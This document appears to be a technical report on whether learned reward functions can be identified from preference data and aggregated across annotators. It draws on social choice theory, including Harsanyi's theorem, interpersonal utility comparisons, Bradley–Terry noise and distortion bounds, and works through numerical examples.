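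Skalse and Abate strengthen the result using their measure of distance between rewards, which ignores differences that don't affect how a reward ranks policies. If the data can't distinguish rewards that differ by S′-redistribution, some rewards that fit the data are the maximum possible distance apart in the new environment. This holds even if the two environments differ only slightly and in a single state.

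These are worst-case results, and they require extreme rewards when the environments are similar. If the probability of A rises only from 50% to 51%, an expected reward of −100 requires x = −5,098 and y = 5,102. If a developer keeps all rewards between −10 and 10, this change shifts the action's expected reward by at most 0.2 (own calculation). So when the environment changes only slightly, limiting the size of the rewards protects against errors that the axioms allow.

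The theorem applies to data that a developer could compute from the expected return of each action, including all the kinds of demonstrations discussed above. It does not apply to noisy comparisons in which people see the outcomes, because they would judge ending in A and ending in B separately. Even these comparisons don't constrain the reward of a transition that was impossible in training but becomes possible in a new environment, because nobody compared it with anything.

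Skalse and Abate point out that writing the reward as R(s, a), which rules out S′-redistribution, helps only if the true reward has that form. In the example, the true reward depends on whether the action leads to A or B, so a reward fixed at 2 for the action would stay at 2 when the correct value rose to 2.4. This error is much smaller than in the worst case, and it comes from including the old probabilities in the reward as if they were part of what people value (own inference).

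Potential shaping causes a similar problem when the discount rate changes. Skalse and Abate prove that if the data leave potential shaping open, they cannot guarantee the correct optimal policy under a different discount rate, except in tasks where actions have no effect on the next state. To see why, write the shaping term for the old rate γ₁ as

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

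The part in square brackets is harmless under the new rate γ₂. The rest is an extra reward for reaching s′. If the rate rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and Φ(s′) = −1,000, the agent receives a bonus of 90 each time it enters s′ (own derivation). The axioms cannot rule out this bonus in advance, because the shaping may leave the order of the trajectories unchanged under the old rate.

### When undetected changes are harmless

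If a developer only wants the best response from a fixed list, any increasing transformation of the rewards is harmless because it preserves their ranking. This also holds for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. With n = 2 and three equally likely responses, the user sees the best one 55.6% of the time, the middle one 33.3% and the worst one 11.1%, whether the rewards are (2, 1, 0) or (2, 1.9, 0) (own calculation).

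A developer can also train a policy using only the ranking. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher. An increasing transformation doesn't change the quantiles. In the example with three options, they are 1, 2/3 and 1/3 under both rewards. A KL-regularised policy with β = 1 then gives the options probabilities of 44.8%, 32.1% and 23.0% (own calculation).

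This makes the policy independent of gaps that the axioms cannot detect, but it doesn't recover how strongly people prefer one response to another. The gap between two quantiles depends on how often the base model writes responses that score between them. If it writes many mediocre responses and few bad ones, the quantile reward places the mediocre responses far above the bad ones, even if people consider the mediocre ones nearly as bad (own inference).

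*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* also studies a family of transformations that a developer could use to transform the quantiles again before training. Within this family, the KL divergence between the resulting policies shrinks to zero as the KL penalty weakens. This doesn't hold for every increasing transformation. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy, doubling them changes the policy by a KL divergence that approaches 0.31 as the penalty weakens, but both policies concentrate on responses very close to the best (own calculation). So with a weak enough penalty, the exact spacing of the rewards has little effect on the quality of the responses, though it still affects how varied they are.

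Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change an ordinary KL-regularised policy, and neither does scaling the reward if the developer adjusts β to match. Scaling can change the policy if the developer combines the learned reward with another quantity. Suppose the total reward is r minus 0.01 for each word. Doubling r then doubles the number of extra words that a given improvement in quality can justify, although the ranking by r alone stays the same (own example).

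If a system refuses to answer when its best response scores below zero, adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt can change whether the user gets an answer. The comparisons do not determine that constant, and none of the axioms constrain it.

If an agent may face any lottery over the options, the only harmless changes to its reward are scaling it and adding the same constant to every option. Potential shaping is also harmless when an agent moves to a new environment with the same discount rate. The axioms allow many other changes, so satisfying them is weak evidence that a reward is suitable for choosing between lotteries or for use in a new environment.

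### Stating the axioms over lotteries

A defender of the axioms might reply that they are too weak only because we apply them to single options. Pareto efficiency can also apply to lotteries over options. It would then require a reward to rank one lottery above another whenever everyone prefers the first.

This version excludes much more. Suppose two people rank three options in the same order and evaluate lotteries by expected value. One has utilities (2, 1.5, 0) and the other (2, 1.8, 0). A gamble gives the best option with probability p and the worst option otherwise. Both people prefer the middle option if p is below 75% and the gamble if p is above 90%. A reward that assigns 2 to the best option and 0 to the worst must therefore assign the middle option a value between 1.5 and 1.8. The ordinary version allows any value between 0 and 2, including the 1 and 1.9 used above, which the lottery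 version excludes (own example).

If there is some lottery that everyone strictly prefers to another, the rewards that satisfy the lottery version are the non-negative weighted sums of people's utilities, with at least one positive weight, plus a constant. This is Harsanyi's theorem, which is closely related to the earlier result about the Pareto cone. With three people and 10 options, the admissible set has at most four dimensions instead of 10 (own inference). The lottery version does not determine the weights, and it cannot detect multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant, because neither affects any choice between lotteries.

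The axiom's main drawback is that a developer needs to know each person's utilities. A profile of rankings doesn't contain them, and pooled comparisons aren't enough either. Halpern and colleagues explain that populations with different average utilities can produce exactly the same pooled choices unless the probability of choosing an option rises linearly with the reward gap. The developer would have to ask people about lotteries or collect several noisy comparisons from each person. If people don't evaluate lotteries by expected value, there may also be no reward that satisfies the axiom.

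The majority axioms can become weaker when we add lotteries. Suppose three people have these utilities for options a, x and y:

| Person | a | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Option a beats x and y by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner, and Condorcet consistency requires it to come first. If we add a coin flip between x and y, the first two people value it at 0.5 and prefer it to a. But the first and third people prefer x to the coin flip, and a still beats x, so a, x and the coin flip form a cycle. No other lottery beats all the rest (own example). Condorcet consistency over lotteries therefore imposes no constraint on this profile, although the ordinary version excludes two thirds of the rankings.

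### Stating the axioms over policies

We could also ask people to rank policies. In a fixed environment, each policy produces a lottery over trajectories, so Pareto efficiency over policies would exclude many increasing transformations. But S′-redistribution, potential shaping and positive scaling never change how a reward orders policies in the original environment. By the argument at the start of this section, no axiom that depends only on that order can detect them (own derivation). Pareto efficiency over policies would therefore allow a reward of 492 for A and −488 for B, as well as the true one. It would also allow −508 for A and 512 for B, which Pareto efficiency over trajectories excludes.

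The axioms can detect S′-redistribution only if they cover more than one environment. Skalse and Abate consider rewards that rank all lotteries over trajectories from each start state the same way, and therefore rank policies the same way under any dynamics. Such rewards differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. An axiom covering all these lotteries could therefore detect redistribution, but people would have to judge outcomes that may never occur in the training environment.

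Another approach is to apply axioms to the trained policy's probabilities. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward can satisfy an aggregation property while the policy trained on it does not. Suppose everyone prefers a to b, but the base policy gives a 10% of the time and b 90%. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 1 in favour of a, the KL-regularised policy gives b 77% of the time. An axiom requiring a to be more likely than b would need a gap above log 9, or about 2.2, and so would exclude rewards with smaller gaps that ordinary Pareto efficiency accepts. Requiring b to have zero probability would exclude every reward with finite values, because a KL-regularised policy gives positive probability to every response the base policy can give (own derivation).

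Majority preferences can also constrain the policy directly. A maximal lottery is a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. If a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery gives it probability one. In Profile 1, where a, b and c form a cycle above d, the maximal lottery gives a, b and c a probability of one third each and d a probability of zero (own calculation).

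Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe as a policy-level version of this idea, adds a KL penalty and has a unique solution. With a uniform base policy, its solution in Profile 1 is the KL-regularised policy for a reward that gives a, b and c equal values and d a value 0.5 lower, with β equal to one divided by the weight on the penalty (own derivation). For a given β, the only change to this reward that leaves the policy the same is adding a constant to all four values. By contrast, six strict rankings satisfy the ranking axioms in Profile 1, with any spacing between the options. None of the six gives this policy, because each places one of a, b and c above the other two.

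## Does anonymity fix how much each person counts?

When Pareto efficiency covers lotteries, a reward must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the axiom does not fix the weights. Anonymity prevents a method from favouring anyone by name, but by itself it excludes no reward on a single profile.

A method could return a reward that copies the third person's ranking in Profile 2, a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d, whenever a profile contains the same three rankings, whoever holds them, and use the Borda count everywhere else. This method is anonymous because swapping rankings between people never changes its output. It also satisfies Pareto efficiency, since both a copied ranking and the Borda count do. Anonymity and Pareto efficiency together therefore allow the same six rankings in Profile 2 as Pareto efficiency alone (own derivation). Anonymity lets a method favour a particular opinion, as long as the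 output doesn't depend on who holds it.

### Symmetric profiles force ties

Adding neutrality can reduce the dimension of the set of allowed rewards. As noted earlier, one renaming of a, b and c in Profile 1 only rearranges the people, so the three must have equal rewards. Pareto efficiency puts d below them. The allowed rewards are then (t, t, t, s) with t greater than s, a set with two dimensions instead of four (own derivation). The other ranking axioms never reduced the dimension.

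Few profiles have this kind of symmetry. On any profile without it, a method can return any reward, provided it returns the matching reward when people swap rankings or options swap names. Only one in 72 profiles of three people and four options is symmetric, and no profile of five people and four options is. This is because repeating a renaming of four options gives every option its old name back after two, three or four rounds. In a symmetric profile, the people fall into groups of exactly that size, and five people can't form equal groups of two, three or four. So in the Habermas Machine elections, where five people rank four statements, anonymity and neutrality together exclude no strict ranking, as long as nobody ranks two statements equally (own derivation).

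### Harsanyi's theorem

The weights themselves come from a result by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, starts from three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function uᵢ represents them by its expected value.
2. The social ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
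3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

The social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

r = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant.

A learned reward meets the second premise automatically if the agent ranks lotteries by expected reward.

If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, the third premise implies that they have the same expected reward. A lottery's expected reward therefore depends only on each person's expected utility. Mixing two lotteries in some proportion mixes each person's expected utility, and the expected reward, in the same proportion. The expected reward must then be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant, since no other function has this property.

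*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives a more concrete version of Harsanyi's proof, partly because the original contained a mistake. Suppose everyone's utility for option d equals their utility for a plus their utility for b minus their utility for c. Everyone is then indifferent between a coin flip over a and b and a coin flip over c and d, so the reward must satisfy r(d) = r(a) + r(b) − r(c). Peitler and Schlag set aside such options one at a time until no remaining option depends on the others. Any reward on the remaining options is some weighted combination of people's utilities, and because of the indifferences, the same weights also give the rewards of the options set aside.

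The three premises allow negative weights. The reward −u₁ − u₂, for example, ranks two lotteries equally whenever both people are indifferent between them, but if both prefer the same lottery, it ranks that one lower. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, note that a stronger Pareto condition makes every weight positive. It requires society to prefer one lottery to another if at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second. The weights may still not be unique. If two people have identical preferences, for example, only the total of their weights matters. The weights are unique only if, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not.

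Annotators are often unsure of their own preferences, and the theorem extends to this case. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent an unsure person by a set of utility functions. The person reserves judgment between two lotteries when the functions disagree. Kurata and Nakamura require that if nobody considers one lottery at least as good as another, society doesn't either. If all the functions agree on how to rank at least one pair of outcomes, this requirement holds exactly when, for every way of choosing one utility function per person, society's set contains a weighted sum of the chosen functions. The result doesn't determine the weights here either, and they can differ from one combination to the next.

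### Equal weights depend on the units

It is tempting to add anonymity and conclude that all the weights must be equal. But preferences over lotteries determine a utility function only up to a positive scale factor and a constant, so 3u₁ represents the first person's preferences exactly as well as u₁ does. Consider two people and three options:

| | a | b | c | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | a |
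| u₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | b |
| u₁ + u₂ | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | c |
| 3u₁ + u₂ | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | a |
| u₁ + 3u₂ | 1 | 3 | 2.4 | b |

Each of the last three rows is an unweighted sum of utility functions that correctly represent the two people's preferences. In every row, the first person ranks a first and b last, and considers c as good as a 60% chance of a and a 40% chance of b. Yet each option has the highest total in one of the rows. Option c wins only if neither weight is more than 1.5 times the other, which covers about a quarter of the directions for two positive weights (own calculation).

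This example is symmetric, since swapping the names of a and b has the same effect as swapping the two people. An anonymous and neutral method that uses only people's preferences over lotteries must therefore give a and b the same reward. That makes the weights equal on the scale in the table, and c wins. But if the second person's utility for c is 0.61 instead of 0.6, the example is no longer symmetric, and anonymity and neutrality allow any positive weights on this profile (own derivation).

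### Which comparisons between people are meaningful?

In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Amartya Sen proposed a way to state what a planner knows about people's utilities. If the planner can't tell two lists of utility functions apart, the social ranking must be the same for both. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, used such invariance axioms to work out which rules each kind of knowledge permits, and Kevin Roberts extended the results in 1980. Similar reasoning applies to identifying rewards from data, because a rule that responds to a change the data can't show relies on information the data don't contain.

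The table summarises the results described in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) and *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The results assume Pareto efficiency, anonymity, continuity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The last of these requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on people's utilities for those two.

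| What the planner can compare between people | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with a separate scale and constant for each person | None |
| Levels: who is worse off | The same increasing transformation for everyone | Utility of the person at a fixed rank, such as the worst off |
| Gains: who gains more from a change | auᵢ + bᵢ, with one common scale | Sum of utilities |
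| Levels and gains | auᵢ + b, with a common scale and constant | Average utility, possibly adjusted for inequality |

Dropping anonymity doesn't help much in the first row, where the only rules left let one person decide everything, as in Arrow's theorem. Measuring the size of each person's own gains doesn't change this, because comparing two of a person's gains, say from x to y and from x to z, takes at least three options, and independence lets the planner look at only two at a time. In the third row, dropping anonymity allows any weighted sum. So anonymity makes the weights equal, but only if we can already compare the size of one person's gain with another's. d'Aspremont and Mongin reach the plain sum in the same way. Their version of Harsanyi's theorem adds a neutrality condition that treats different people's utility numbers as comparable, and anonymity then makes the weights equal.

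In the two-person example, different changes to the utilities affect the two rules. If we add 1 to all of the first person's utilities, c still has the highest sum, but the rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person selects b instead of c. If we instead triple the first person's utilities, the worst-off rule still selects c, but a now has the highest sum (own calculation).

Even the last row is restrictive. Roberts gives the example of a rule that ranks utilities of (10, 10) equal to (8, 14). It must also rank (10, 10) equal to (9, 12) and to (6, 18), because these comparisons differ from the first only by a common scale and constant. The rule therefore can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows.

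A developer can avoid comparing people's utility scales by measuring each person's gain over a fixed bad outcome, such as receiving no answer, and multiplying the gains instead of adding utilities. Hall and colleagues describe this rule, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Tripling one person's utilities triples every product, so the ranking stays the same. But the rule requires a fixed outcome that everyone considers worse than every option. Peitler and Schlag also point out that Nash's solution does not come from a social ranking that satisfies the expected-utility axioms, so a developer who applies the rule to lotteries gives up Harsanyi's second premise.

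People may also disagree about how to compare themselves with others. Roberts (1996) studied methods for merging conflicting comparisons into one in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*. If the comparisons cover only levels and gains, the only method that meets his mild conditions adopts one person's comparisons and ignores the rest. Asking the annotators how much each of them should count therefore raises the same problem again, because their answers may conflict and would also have to be merged.

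### Giving everyone the same range

The most common proposal for fixing the units is to set each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1, then add everyone's utilities. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from axioms in 1999. Peitler and Schlag give a simpler derivation that shows how anonymity can determine the weights.

They keep the expected-utility axioms, strong Pareto efficiency and anonymity, and let the social ranking depend only on preferences over the available options. Their new condition is that removing an option must not change how society ranks the rest if each person considers some lottery over the other options exactly as good as the removed one.

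Suppose that for each person there is a special option that is best for them and worst for everyone else. When only these special options are available, a symmetry argument like the one for Profile 1 gives them all the same reward. On the scale from 0 to 1, a person's special option is worth 1 to that person and 0 to the others, so its reward is that person's weight, and all the weights must be equal. Adding the original options and then removing the special ones changes nothing, since both lists give each person the same range, so equal weights also apply to the original options. The theorem requires at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, and with fewer than 2n + 1, other methods also satisfy the axioms. A language model has more than the 2,004 possible responses needed for a thousand annotators.

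In the two-person example, both utility functions already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling changes nothing and c wins. Suppose we add an option d, which is worth 0 to the first person and −1 to the second. The second person's range doubles, so rescaling halves that person's differences between a, b and c. Option a now scores 1.5, c scores 1.4 and b scores 1 (own example). Adding an option that nobody wants has changed the winner, because the second person's dislike of it reduced that person's weight. Hall and colleagues construct a similar case and warn that people could use such options to manipulate the outcome. In reward learning, the list of options often comes from sampling a model, so each person's weight would depend on which bad responses the model wrote.

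Peitler and Schlag reply that the other options can provide information the planner ought to use. They borrow an example from Pearce about five children. Four would receive 1,001 toys under policy x and 1,000 under policy y, while the fifth would die under x and live under y. If x and y are the only options, every child's utilities are 0 and 1, so x wins by four to one. With only two options, relative utilitarianism is majority voting (own inference), which matters for datasets with two responses per prompt. If there are also options under which each of the other children would die, one extra toy becomes a tiny fraction of each of those children's utility range, and y wins.

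The second theorem therefore measures each person's range over all possible options, including unavailable ones, so the ranking no longer depends on which responses a model produced. But someone still has to decide which options count as possible. If gibberish counts and one person hates it twice as much as another does, the first person may have about half the second's weight on every serious question.

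The choice of units can also reverse a realistic decision. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a firm could charge students $20 and adults $35, or everyone $30. Consumer surplus, the standard measure of buyers' gains in money, is higher with the single price, at $82,500 compared with $71,250. On the scale from 0 to 1, the single price lowers students from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises adults from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are equal in size, relative utilitarianism therefore favours separate prices. Both sums are consistent with everyone's preferences, but adding dollars gives more weight to people who would pay more, while adding scores on the 0-to-1 scale treats someone who barely cares like someone who cares a great deal.

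### Measuring reward in units of noise

A developer with enough comparisons from each annotator could fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person and add the fitted rewards. This also fixes the units, which implicitly decides how much each person counts. Suppose person i's choices follow this model, with βᵢ measuring how consistently they choose between options with utilities uᵢ. The fitted reward is then βᵢuᵢ plus a constant, so the sum weights each person's utilities by βᵢ, and people who choose more consistently count for more (own derivation).

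In the example, let β₁ = 3 and β₂ = 1. The first person prefers a to b about 95% of the time, and the second prefers b to a about 73% of the time. The sum of their fitted rewards is 3u₁ + u₂, so a wins. If the two were equally consistent, c would win. Someone who always chose the option they preferred would in theory have unlimited weight. In practice, only the number of comparisons and any penalty the developer places on large rewards would limit it.

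Giving less weight to people who waver is defensible if they waver because they care little about the difference. But they may also waver because they are tired, are working in a second language, or understand the subject well enough to see both sides. The comparisons don't distinguish these causes. If the developer doesn't know each person's βᵢ, the data don't determine the scale or constant for each person, which is the case in the first row of the table of comparisons. Assuming the same β for everyone moves the problem to the third row, so the usual noise model contains an assumption about how to compare people (own inference).

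Fitting one model to everyone's pooled comparisons reduces the effect without removing it. If each person labels every pair the same number of times, the pooled model also ranks a first when β₁ = 3 and c first when both βs are 1. The first person's influence is limited, though, because nobody can choose an option more than 100% of the time. Anyone who labels more pairs also gains influence (own calculation).

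Rescaling each person's fitted reward to run from 0 to 1 cancels βᵢ and gives relative utilitarianism again. This requires enough comparisons to estimate each person's best and worst options well, and it makes the result depend on bad responses again.

### Is the sum a measure of welfare?

Harsanyi presented his theorem as a justification of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that the theorem concerns only the utilities that represent preferences over lotteries, and does not connect the size of those utilities to well-being.

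In the two-person example, both people have a utility of 0.6 for c, so each considers c as good as a 60% chance of their favourite option and a 40% chance of their least favourite. Suppose each person's well-being is the square of their utility, so both accept less well-being on average in exchange for certainty. Option c gives each of them a well-being of 0.36, for a total of 0.72, compared with 1 for a or b. Harsanyi's sum puts c first, although c has the lowest total well-being (own example).

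Harsanyi answered that if society should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare only hides that we are acting as utilitarians. Sen thought we could judge the size of welfare gains by introspection, without reference to gambles. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on different grounds, arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't refer to any one numerical scale precisely enough for the objection to be substantive. On her view, Harsanyi could legitimately make utilitarianism precise by choosing the scale that preferences over lotteries provide, and the remaining dispute is about the meaning of a word.

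This reply is a good one for anyone who doubts that introspection can reveal whether one gain in well-being is exactly twice another, but it doesn't help with the weights on different people. Greaves accepts the separate objection that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum of well-being, because each person's utility scale comes from that person's preferences alone. She sets this problem aside, but it is the one a developer faces when combining annotators' preferences.

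In 1967, Peter Diamond questioned the premise that a social ranking should satisfy the expected-utility axioms. If option a benefits only one of two people and option b benefits only the other, tossing a coin between them seems fairer than choosing a. But with equal weights, a, b and the coin toss all have the same expected reward.

Sen's objection also has a counterpart in reward learning. A Bradley–Terry fit takes its scale from how often people err, while Harsanyi's theorem concerns the scale behind their choices between lotteries. The two scales agree only if people's errors depend on differences in lottery utility. Suppose two people's choices between lotteries put their best option at 1, their worst at 0 and a middle option at 0.5, but their error rates put the middle option at 0.8 (own example). The sum of their fitted rewards then ranks the middle option above a gamble with a 70%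 chance of the best option and a 30% chance of the worst, although both people prefer the gamble. The learned reward therefore violates Pareto efficiency over lotteries, even though the two people have identical preferences and identical weights.

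## Can the data show whether the axioms apply?

Pareto efficiency constrains a pair only if everyone agrees on which option is better. But most preference datasets pool everyone's answers, so for a pair a and b they show only a's win rate, the share of answers that favoured a.

Suppose a wins 90% of its comparisons with b. Like the 60% share in the first section, this figure could come from a shared preference or a divided population. If everyone prefers a but makes a mistake one time in ten, Pareto efficiency requires r(a) > r(b). If 90% of people always choose a and 10% always choose b, the axiom allows either order. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in economic experiments.

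A third possibility is that 80% of people prefer a, and the other 20% are indifferent and pick at random because they have to choose. Ordinary Pareto efficiency doesn't apply because some people don't prefer a. But the stronger version used with Harsanyi's theorem does apply, because some people prefer a and nobody prefers b. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences between people, judgments that a forced choice hides, or both.

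### Rewards that pass for some populations and for all of them

When several populations could have produced the same win rates, a developer doesn't know the admissible set. A reward is possibly admissible if it satisfies the axioms for at least one of these populations, and certainly admissible if it does so for all of them.

Si discusses an experiment by Clithero in which people chose between snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's beat fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat beat fruit snacks 61% of the time. No single Bradley–Terry reward fits these figures, since the first two imply that KitKat should beat fruit snacks about 88% of the time (own arithmetic). Si shows that people who never make mistakes could produce all three:

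| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat ≻ M&M's ≻ fruit snacks |
| 23% | fruit snacks ≻ KitKat ≻ M&M's |
| 16% | fruit snacks ≻ M&M's ≻ KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat ≻ fruit snacks ≻ M&M's |

People here don't all agree on any pair, so Pareto efficiency allows all six rankings. But a population in which everyone prefers KitKat to M&M's could produce the same win rates. Suppose everyone prefers KitKat to M&M's by 1.66, and so picks M&M's by mistake 16% of the time. Suppose also that about 62% of people prefer M&M's to fruit snacks by 2.74, and the rest like fruit snacks so much that they always choose them (own calculation). For this population, Pareto efficiency requires KitKat to rank above M&M's.

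Neither of the other pairs can be unanimous if everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model. If everyone preferred M&M's to fruit snacks, M&M's would beat KitKat more often than fruit snacks do, but M&M's beat KitKat only 16% of the time and fruit snacks beat it 39% of the time. If everyone preferred KitKat to fruit snacks but chose it only 61% of the time, their win rates against M&M's could differ by at most 22 percentage points, but they differ by 42. So all six rankings are possibly admissible, and the three that put KitKat above M&M's are certainly admissible (own derivation).

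Two general results follow for people who use the Bradley–Terry model, including people so consistent that they never make mistakes:

- If no win rate is 0% or 100%, every reward is possibly admissible under Pareto efficiency. A crowd of error-free people can reproduce the choices of one person who makes mistakes, and by the Luce model some members of that crowd hold each possible ranking. No pair is then unanimous.
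- At least one ranking is always certainly admissible. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b more than half the time and does at least as well as b against every other option. Its average win rate, which is its Borda score, must therefore be higher. Ranking the options by Borda score satisfies Pareto efficiency whichever population produced the data.

(Both are own derivations.)

Pooled comparisons can therefore show that a reward satisfies Pareto efficiency, but they can show a violation only if some option always wins. A developer who wants a guarantee should use the certainly admissible set. This may mean ranking a above b when some people really prefer b, but the guarantee is available on every dataset. Bradley–Terry training provides it if each option has its own reward and people compare all pairs equally often, because the fit then follows the Borda order. With linear rewards,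 Bradley–Terry training can fail to provide the guarantee, and if annotators make mistakes, the pooled data may not reveal the failure.

Pooled data can also show that the assumptions about people are wrong. Si considers win rates of 90% for a over b, 90% for b over c and only 60% for a over c. If 90% of people hold each of the first two preferences, at least 80% must prefer a to c. Si shows that no mixture of people can produce these figures if each person's choices depend only on differences in utility. For these figures to arise, some pairs must be harder to compare than others. But in the two experiments Si reanalyses, disagreement between people is enough to explain the pooled choices well.

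### What pooled win rates determine

The majority axioms are easier to apply if "majority" means a majority of the answers, but people who choose more consistently then have more influence on which option wins. Suppose 40% of people always choose a, and the other 60% slightly prefer b and choose it 55% of the time. Option a wins 67% of comparisons, although most people prefer b. If a wins a share p of the comparisons, the share of people who prefer it is at least 2p − 1, because people who don't prefer it choose it at most half the time. A win rate above 75% therefore guarantees that most people prefer a (own derivation).

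In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study which voting methods a developer can compute from pooled win rates. The output of such a method can't change when two people swap only some of their comparisons, which is a stronger condition than anonymity. They prove that among scoring rules, which give points for each position in a person's ranking, only the Borda count meets this condition.

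They compare one pair of people who rank three options as b ≻ a ≻ c and c ≻ a ≻ b with another pair who rank them as a ≻ b ≻ c and c ≻ b ≻ a. Every pairwise comparison is tied within each pair. But nobody in the first pair ranks a first, and nobody in the second ranks b first, so a method that counts first places would need to tell the two pairs apart.

| Quantity | Do pooled win rates determine it? |
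|---|---|
| Borda scores | Yes |
| Which option wins a majority of the answers | Yes |
| Number of majority contests each option wins (Copeland's rule) | Yes, if a majority of the answers decides each contest |
| Which option most people prefer, if people make mistakes | Only if the win rate is far enough from 50% |
| Which option most people rank first | No |
| Whether everyone prefers a to b, if people make mistakes | No, though the data can sometimes rule it out |
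| Average utility of each option | No |
| How equally an option benefits people | No |

### Why win rates hide average welfare

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that unlimited pooled comparisons don't determine even the order of the options' average utilities. Their example has two options and people who never make mistakes. Option a is worth 0 to everyone, and b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so b is better, with an average utility of 1. If b is instead worth 1 and −3 to the two halves, its average is −1 and a is better, but half the people still choose each option. A method that uses only these choices must return the same reward in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

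Mistakes reveal something about how strong each person's preference is, but they don't solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues show that a linear link is necessary, and the Bradley–Terry model doesn't have one. Its logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so a very strong preference affects the win rate little more than a fairly strong one. For example, suppose 92% of people prefer a by 3.8 and choose it 97.8% of the time, while 8% prefer b by 50 and always choose it. Option a again wins 90% of comparisons, but the average preference favors b by 0.5 (own example).

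*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that standard training methods can't reliably use anonymous comparisons to produce the KL-regularised policy that is best for average reward. If they could, a developer could work backwards from the policy to the average reward, which those comparisons don't determine.

An egalitarian developer also needs to know how benefits are spread. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Their averages are equal, but multiplying people's utilities favours the first response. The win rate is 50%, but it would also be 50% if both responses were worth 2 to everyone, so the developer can't use it to tell whether there is a reason to choose the first.

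Additional assumptions can recover some of the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training orders options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each. This assumption is a reasonable approximation when annotators make similar errors about every response. It fails when some responses are much more divisive than others, which is when the method of aggregation matters most.

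They also propose a reward model that estimates a mean and a variance for each response, and they use it to measure how much of the variation in utility the responses explain. That share was 0.89 for judgments of helpfulness alone, 0.77 for judgments of harmlessness alone, and 0.53 for a dataset that mixed the two, with GPT-3.5 relabelling half the comparisons. The method can therefore detect that a dataset combines conflicting criteria. But it treats a person's random errors and disagreement between people as the same kind of variation, so it can't show which of them produced a 90% win rate.

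### How much welfare can this ambiguity cost?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss in average utility using distortion, a concept from voting theory. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method chooses, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half the highest possible average utility.

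They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same consistency β. The number of comparisons is unlimited, and each response can have its own reward. Without a KL limit on the policy, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for every number of options if each person answers one comparison. Maximal lotteries achieve this bound. Bradley–Terry training has a distortion of at most the square of this number, and for large β its distortion is at least about β, twice the best possible.

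| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible distortion | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

(Calculated from the paper's formulas.)

Distortion increases as people become more consistent, because their mistakes then reveal less about the strength of their preferences. Suppose β = 5 and there are many options. About 20% of people value one option, a, at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80% value a at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses a, while the majority chooses the alternative to a only 62% of the time. Every comparison therefore splits 50–50, and no method can tell which option is a. But the average utility of a is 0.2, and that of every other option is 0.08. (The construction is the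 paper's, with numbers chosen for this report.) As the minority's share and the majority's utilities shrink together, the ratio of these averages approaches 2.53.

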